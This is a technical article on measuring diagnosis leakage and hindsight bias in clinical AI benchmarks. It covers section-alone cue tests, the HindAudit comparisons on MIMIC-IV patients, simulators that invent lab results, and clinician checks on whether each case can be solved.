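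A high score is therefore a reason to read the cases that the model solved. A finding such as "dilated appendix" is fair evidence, but the text needs editing if the model relied on a phrase such as "consistent with". The test is most useful for parts of a case that should reveal almost nothing about the diagnosis, such as the names of the available tests, the number of completed lines in an examination template, or the results with all values removed. A score well above the baseline on those parts is hard to explain without a leak.

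A low score doesn't prove that the text is free of cues, because a cue may appear only when two sections are combined. For example, a detailed heart examination and a history of a swollen ankle are each unremarkable, but together they suggest that the doctor suspected heart failure. Feng and colleagues found a similar effect in SNLI, where adding a single noun from the premise raised a hypothesis-only model's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, although the noun usually wouldn't help a person. Builders should test pairs of sections too, although they can't test every combination.

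Deleting every case that a section-alone model can solve would remove patients with clear, legitimate evidence, and it can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of deleting every false hypothesis that contains "no". The word then appears mostly in true and open hypotheses, so it becomes a cue for those instead. They suggest balancing cues across the answers, which for a simulation could mean giving every patient the same examination template.

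The builder can also keep all the cases and publish two scores, one for the cases the section-alone model solved and one for the rest. When Gururangan and colleagues did this with three leading programs on SNLI, accuracy was about 92% to 93% on the first group and 69% to 73% on the second.

### HindAudit: four texts about the same patient

Section-alone tests measure how much a text reveals, but they can't show whether doctors had the same information when the patient arrived. Zhu and colleagues designed HindAudit to check this by comparing different texts about the same patient. They selected 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, covering the 50 most common diagnosis groups. They excluded injuries, mental disorders, transfers from other hospitals, and patients whose diagnosis seemed to be known before admission.

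Most of these admissions were training data. The main comparison used 1,053 test patients who had a triage record and a summary that passed DiagGym's filter. Four language models (Microsoft's Phi-4 and three sizes of Qwen2.5) read one text at a time and ranked the 50 diagnosis groups. Random guessing would put the correct group first 2% of the time.

| Text | What it contains | Correct first choice, average of four models |
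|---|---|---|
| Complaint only | Sex and chief complaint | 25.2% |
| Presentation-time reconstruction | Sex, triage record, allergies, past illnesses, family history | 25.4% |
| Benchmark-style summary | A model's account of the patient before reaching hospital, written from the full record | 39.7% |
| Discharge history | Everything in the discharge summary before the physical examination | 45.3% |

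The models' accuracy was therefore 14.2 percentage points higher with the summary than with the reconstruction, and 19.8 points higher with the discharge history. Zhu and colleagues checked whether anything besides the texts' content could explain these gaps.

| Check | Gain from the summary | Gain from the discharge history |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 14.2 points | 19.8 points |
| Diagnosis words deleted from every text | 14.8 | 20.3 |
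| Reconstruction rewritten as a narrative, five models | 13.2 | 18.8 |
| Differently worded prompt, one model | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| Replication on 1,091 other patients | 11.1 | 18.1 |

The replication matters because the team found the original gap while exploring the data. Before repeating the comparison, they wrote down a rule that both gaps had to be statistically significant and at least 5 points, and both met it. The patients were new but came from the same hospital, so this is not independent confirmation. The gap's size also depends on the prompt. With the alternative wording, the discharge history's advantage for that model fell from 20.7 points to 7.1.

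Deleting the names of diagnoses lowered accuracy on every text by 3 to 5 points but left the gaps between them as large as before. The text classifier's most informative words were mostly symptoms, synonyms and abbreviations, such as "melena" (black stools caused by bleeding) for a haemorrhage in the gut. The team then also deleted words about tests, treatment, the hospital stay and past illnesses from the summaries. The classifier still reached 49.9% accuracy, compared with about 36% from the chief complaint alone.

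The gain from the summary varied widely between diseases. It was 48 points for a blocked intestine, 34 for a stroke caused by a clot and 32 for heart failure, although each group had only 10 to 31 patients. The summary produced no gain for nausea and vomiting or for headache, where the recorded diagnosis is the complaint itself. A benchmark's average therefore depends on its mix of diseases.

### Why the gap is an upper bound

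Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented patient. The triage record describes a 68-year-old woman with weakness, a fast pulse and low blood pressure. The summary written from her discharge record adds two days of black, tarry stools and daily ibuprofen for knee pain. Both details point to bleeding in the stomach or intestine, which ibuprofen can cause.

The patient may have mentioned the stools and the tablets to the first doctor who asked. If so, they are ordinary history, and the reconstruction lacks them only because MIMIC-IV has no note from the emergency physician. Or the author of the discharge summary may have picked them out of a longer conversation because the bleeding made them relevant. The text is the same either way. The gap between the two texts therefore reflects both hindsight and what a doctor could have learned at the bedside, so hindsight probably explains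 only part of it.

This bound isn't perfectly strict, because the reconstruction takes past illnesses from the discharge summary and could also contain some hindsight, which would make the gap too small. The effect is unlikely to be large, since adding these sections and the triage measurements to the complaint raised average accuracy by only 0.2 points.

Estimating the effect of hindsight would require notes that doctors wrote at admission and never changed. Until such notes are available, a benchmark's builder can publish a second score beside the main one, using only the information recorded when the patient arrived. If an agent scores 60% on the benchmark and 45% on the triage information for the same patients, up to 15 points may depend on when the text was written.

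### Agents that can order tests

The models in the main comparison had to answer from one text. Zhu and colleagues also tested six interactive agents, with 7 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on the same 1,053 patients. Each agent started with one of the texts and could make up to eight requests for blood tests, urine tests, the first scan or the admission examination, which the simulator answered with real results.

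On average, the agents scored 30.7% with the presentation-time reconstruction. They scored 7.2 points higher with the benchmark-style summary and 12.5 points higher with the discharge history. These gaps are smaller than those in the main comparison, probably because the test results supplied some of the missing information.

Between the summary and the reconstruction, only Phi-4 and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 swapped places in the ranking, and they were close in both. A benchmark whose text was written with hindsight may therefore still show which of two agents is better, even if it overstates how often either would be right in a hospital. But the comparison covered only six agents of very different sizes, so it is weak evidence that such a benchmark can rank agents of similar strength.

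### An error in comparing probabilities

Zhu and colleagues missed the effect of the summaries in an earlier test because they compared average probabilities. They had trained one text classifier on summaries and another on chief complaints. The average probability given to the correct diagnosis was 0.192 for the summary classifier and 0.190 for the complaint classifier, which suggested that the summaries added nothing. But the summary classifier ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49.1% of cases, compared with 35.7% for the complaint classifier.

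The summary classifier was under-confident, often choosing the right diagnosis but giving it a low probability. After the team adjusted both classifiers to better match their confidence to their accuracy, the average probabilities differed by 0.131. The team still reported the earlier test as a failure because they had specified in advance that it would use raw probabilities. Builders comparing two classifiers should use accuracy or a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities, such as the negative log-likelihood.

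### Measuring the results that a simulator invents

HindAudit also tested whether a simulator that has the diagnosis invents laboratory results that reveal it. Zhu and colleagues trained a statistical model, using only real data, to estimate the diagnosis from a set of blood results. They then gave the model both real and invented results for 460 patients. The simulators received the discharge history with the final diagnosis, the history alone, or only the sex and chief complaint.

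In every setting, the team found that the invented results made the disease harder to identify than the real ones did. If the diagnosis had leaked into the invented results, they should have made it easier. Across five simulators, adding the diagnosis to the history improved the judge's accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

This result doesn't show that it is safe to give a gatekeeper the whole case file. The discharge history already contains much of the answer, so the final diagnosis may add little. When the simulators had the history and the diagnosis, their results were slightly more revealing than when they had only the complaint. Removing the diagnosis from the file while keeping the history is therefore unlikely to help much.

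#### Signal retention

*Signal retention* measures how much of the diagnostic information in real results survives in the invented ones. It compares the average probability that the judge gives to the true diagnosis, after subtracting what guessing would give:

retention = (probability from simulated results − chance) / (probability from real results − chance)

Retention is 1 when the simulated results are as informative as real ones and 0 when they are no better than guessing. With 50 diagnosis groups, chance is 1/50, or 0.02. One subset contained 175 patients with conditions that doctors usually diagnose through blood and urine tests, such as kidney failure. For these patients, the judge gave the true diagnosis an average probability of 0.264 when given real results and 0.110 when given results invented by a gatekeeper with 32 billion parameters. Retention is therefore (0.110 − 0.02) /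 (0.264 − 0.02), or about 0.37, so the gatekeeper lost nearly two thirds of the signal.

Across all 460 patients, prompted gatekeepers retained 16% to 32% of the signal when they worked without earlier real results. DiagGym, a simulator trained on hospital records, retained 72%. A more flexible judge recovered more from the gatekeepers' results (43% to 62%), so a retention figure is meaningful only with a description of the judge. DiagGym retained more than the gatekeepers with both judges.

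#### Drift towards typical results

Invented results can contain less information overall and still make a case easier, because a gatekeeper tends to replace a patient's unusual results with typical ones. Suppose most patients with a serious infection have an abnormal white cell count, but one patient's count was normal. A gatekeeper that has the diagnosis may invent a high count, which removes the result that made the case difficult.

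Zhu and colleagues counted how often a gatekeeper changed a normal result to the abnormal one typical of the diagnosis. They used real results that were normal even though at least 60% of patients with the same diagnosis had an abnormal one. The 32-billion-parameter gatekeeper changed 61% of these when it had the discharge history and the diagnosis, and 39% when it had only the patient's sex and complaint. The 72-billion-parameter version also changed 61% when it had the history and diagnosis.

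This could explain a surprising result from the 175 patients. An agent included the correct diagnosis among its first five 8.0 percentage points more often with the gatekeeper's invented results than with the real ones, although the judge found the invented results less informative. The agent may have needed only a few obvious values, whereas the judge used up to 300 different measurements. This explanation is still a hypothesis because the uncertainty is large (2.3 to 13.7 points) and the team chose this subset after the main test.

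The main agent test was inconclusive because the agent barely used its laboratory results. It scored 20.7% with real results and 19.6% with none, so even a badly flawed simulator could hardly have changed its score. A builder should first run the agent without any results, because if it scores the same as it does with real ones, comparing simulators won't show whether they leak.

HindAudit covers one American hospital and open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so its figures may not apply to the larger commercial models that some benchmarks use as gatekeepers. The simulator tests also covered only laboratory panels. These are mostly numbers, and interpretive words such as "elevated" or "consistent with" appeared in only 0.4% of the 32-billion-parameter gatekeeper's results for the 175 patients. Imaging, pathology and endoscopy reports are free text, so a gatekeeper has many more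 opportunities to include a conclusion. Zhu and colleagues warn that leaks could be larger in these reports but did not measure them.

### Comparing original and rewritten findings

The most direct way to measure the effect of interpretation is to give an agent the same cases with and without it. No published study seems to have done this for individual findings.

Two studies come close to testing how much the text gives away. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, models scored about 6% higher on average when they had the radiology reports as well as the images. But a report contains both observations and conclusions, so the improvement could come from either. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) describes a test that removes the normal findings from published cases before a model diagnoses them. The same method would work with interpretations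 removed instead.

The experiment needs records whose authors wrote down both the observation and the conclusion, because otherwise the rewriter would have to invent features. Each patient appears in four versions. The example is an invented colonoscopy report for a patient with ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the large bowel.

| Version | Text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Continuous erythema and shallow ulcers from rectum to mid-colon, consistent with ulcerative colitis" | Score on the record as written |
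| Reworded, with conclusion | "The lining is red, with shallow ulcers and no healthy gaps, from the rectum to the middle of the colon. Consistent with ulcerative colitis." | Effect of the new wording alone |
| Reworded, without conclusion | The same description without the last sentence | Effect of removing the conclusion |
| Reworded, with a wrong conclusion | The same description, ending "Consistent with Crohn's disease" | Whether the agent copies the conclusion |

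The wrong conclusion is useful because showing that a cue exists doesn't show that models use it, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out. That study changes one cue and leaves the rest of the text alone, so any change in the answer must come from the cue. If the agent changes its diagnosis to Crohn's disease here, it has followed the conclusion rather than the description, which fits ulcerative colitis better.

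Pairing by patient makes the comparison more precise because each patient serves as their own control. Suppose an agent diagnoses 400 patients from the reworded text, once with the correct conclusion and once without:

| | Right without the conclusion | Wrong without the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the conclusion | 190 | 90 |
| Wrong with the conclusion | 30 | 90 |

Accuracy falls from 70% (280 of 400) to 55% (220 of 400). The difference depends only on the 120 patients whose result changed. Of these, 90 went from correct to incorrect and 30 from incorrect to correct, so the drop is (90 − 30) / 400, or 15 points. Its standard error is √(120 − 60²/400) / 400, or about 2.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 10 to 20 points. With two separate groups of 400 patients, the interval would be about 8 to 22 points.

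The 15 points would still be an upper limit on the leak, because the doctor who performed the colonoscopy saw the bowel and may have included details in the conclusion that the description lacks. Clinicians can help separate the leak from the loss of these details by diagnosing a sample of the cases with and without the conclusion. If they do equally well without it, removing it probably took away little real evidence.

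The same records could show how much a gatekeeper leaks when it invents free text. The builder hides a real report and has the gatekeeper invent two replacements, one using the whole case file and one using only the information available at presentation. Clinicians who don't know the source of each report then mark any conclusions and guess the diagnosis. Comparing their accuracy on the real and invented reports would extend HindAudit's laboratory test to imaging, pathology and endoscopy. The team should decide in advance what difference would count as a leak and report results for each type of document, since results for pathology reports are likely to differ from those for chest X-ray reports.

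### Checking that clinicians can still solve the case

Heavy editing can remove the evidence along with the answer, so the last test checks whether the remaining information is enough.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiagnosisArena*, included a check of this kind when they built a benchmark from 4,175 journal case reports. They removed text about treatment and follow-up, then discarded every case that any of three language models solved in either of two attempts. They kept a remaining case only if other models all agreed that it contained enough clues for a sound route to the diagnosis, which left 1,783 cases. They then dropped cases for which DeepSeek-R1 could not reach a consensus on a relevant diagnosis in eight attempts, and physicians rejected those with missing information or an ambiguous diagnosis, leaving 1,113 cases in the final benchmark.

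The physicians' review is a useful safeguard, but the model-based steps affect what the score means. The team removed cases that some models solved easily, then cases for which another model found no consistent answer. OpenAI's o3 solved 51.1% of the remaining cases. That score partly reflects the selection, so it would be hard to compare with a score from unselected patients. Agreement among models is also weak evidence that a case is solvable, because they may all rely on the same leftover cue.

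In a better check, two clinicians who have not seen the diagnosis receive exactly what an agent could obtain, and each writes a ranked list of diagnoses. The builder then reveals the answer and asks whether the text supports it and what is missing. This second step is needed because the clinicians may miss a diagnosis that the text supports if the case is difficult. Physicians solved about one in five cases in SDBench, but the rest weren't necessarily unsolvable. For rare diseases, the clinicians should be specialists in the field.

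Comparing the clinicians' answers with the section-alone test helps the builder decide which cases to look at again:

| Clinicians with the full case | Model with one section | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve it | Fails | The diagnosis requires several pieces of evidence | Keep the case |
| Solve it | Solves it | One section contains decisive evidence or a leaked conclusion | Read that section and edit any conclusion |
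| Fail | Fails | The case is very hard, or the editing removed too much | Ask what is missing; restore it if the doctors had it at the time |
| Fail | Solves it | The model used a cue that people overlook, or remembers the published case | Look for the cue; drop the case if the model may have seen the article in training |

A builder who restores information to a case should repeat the name search and the section-alone test, because the restored detail may be the one that gives away the diagnosis. If no version can be solved without giving away the diagnosis, the case can still test treatment or the choice of investigations.
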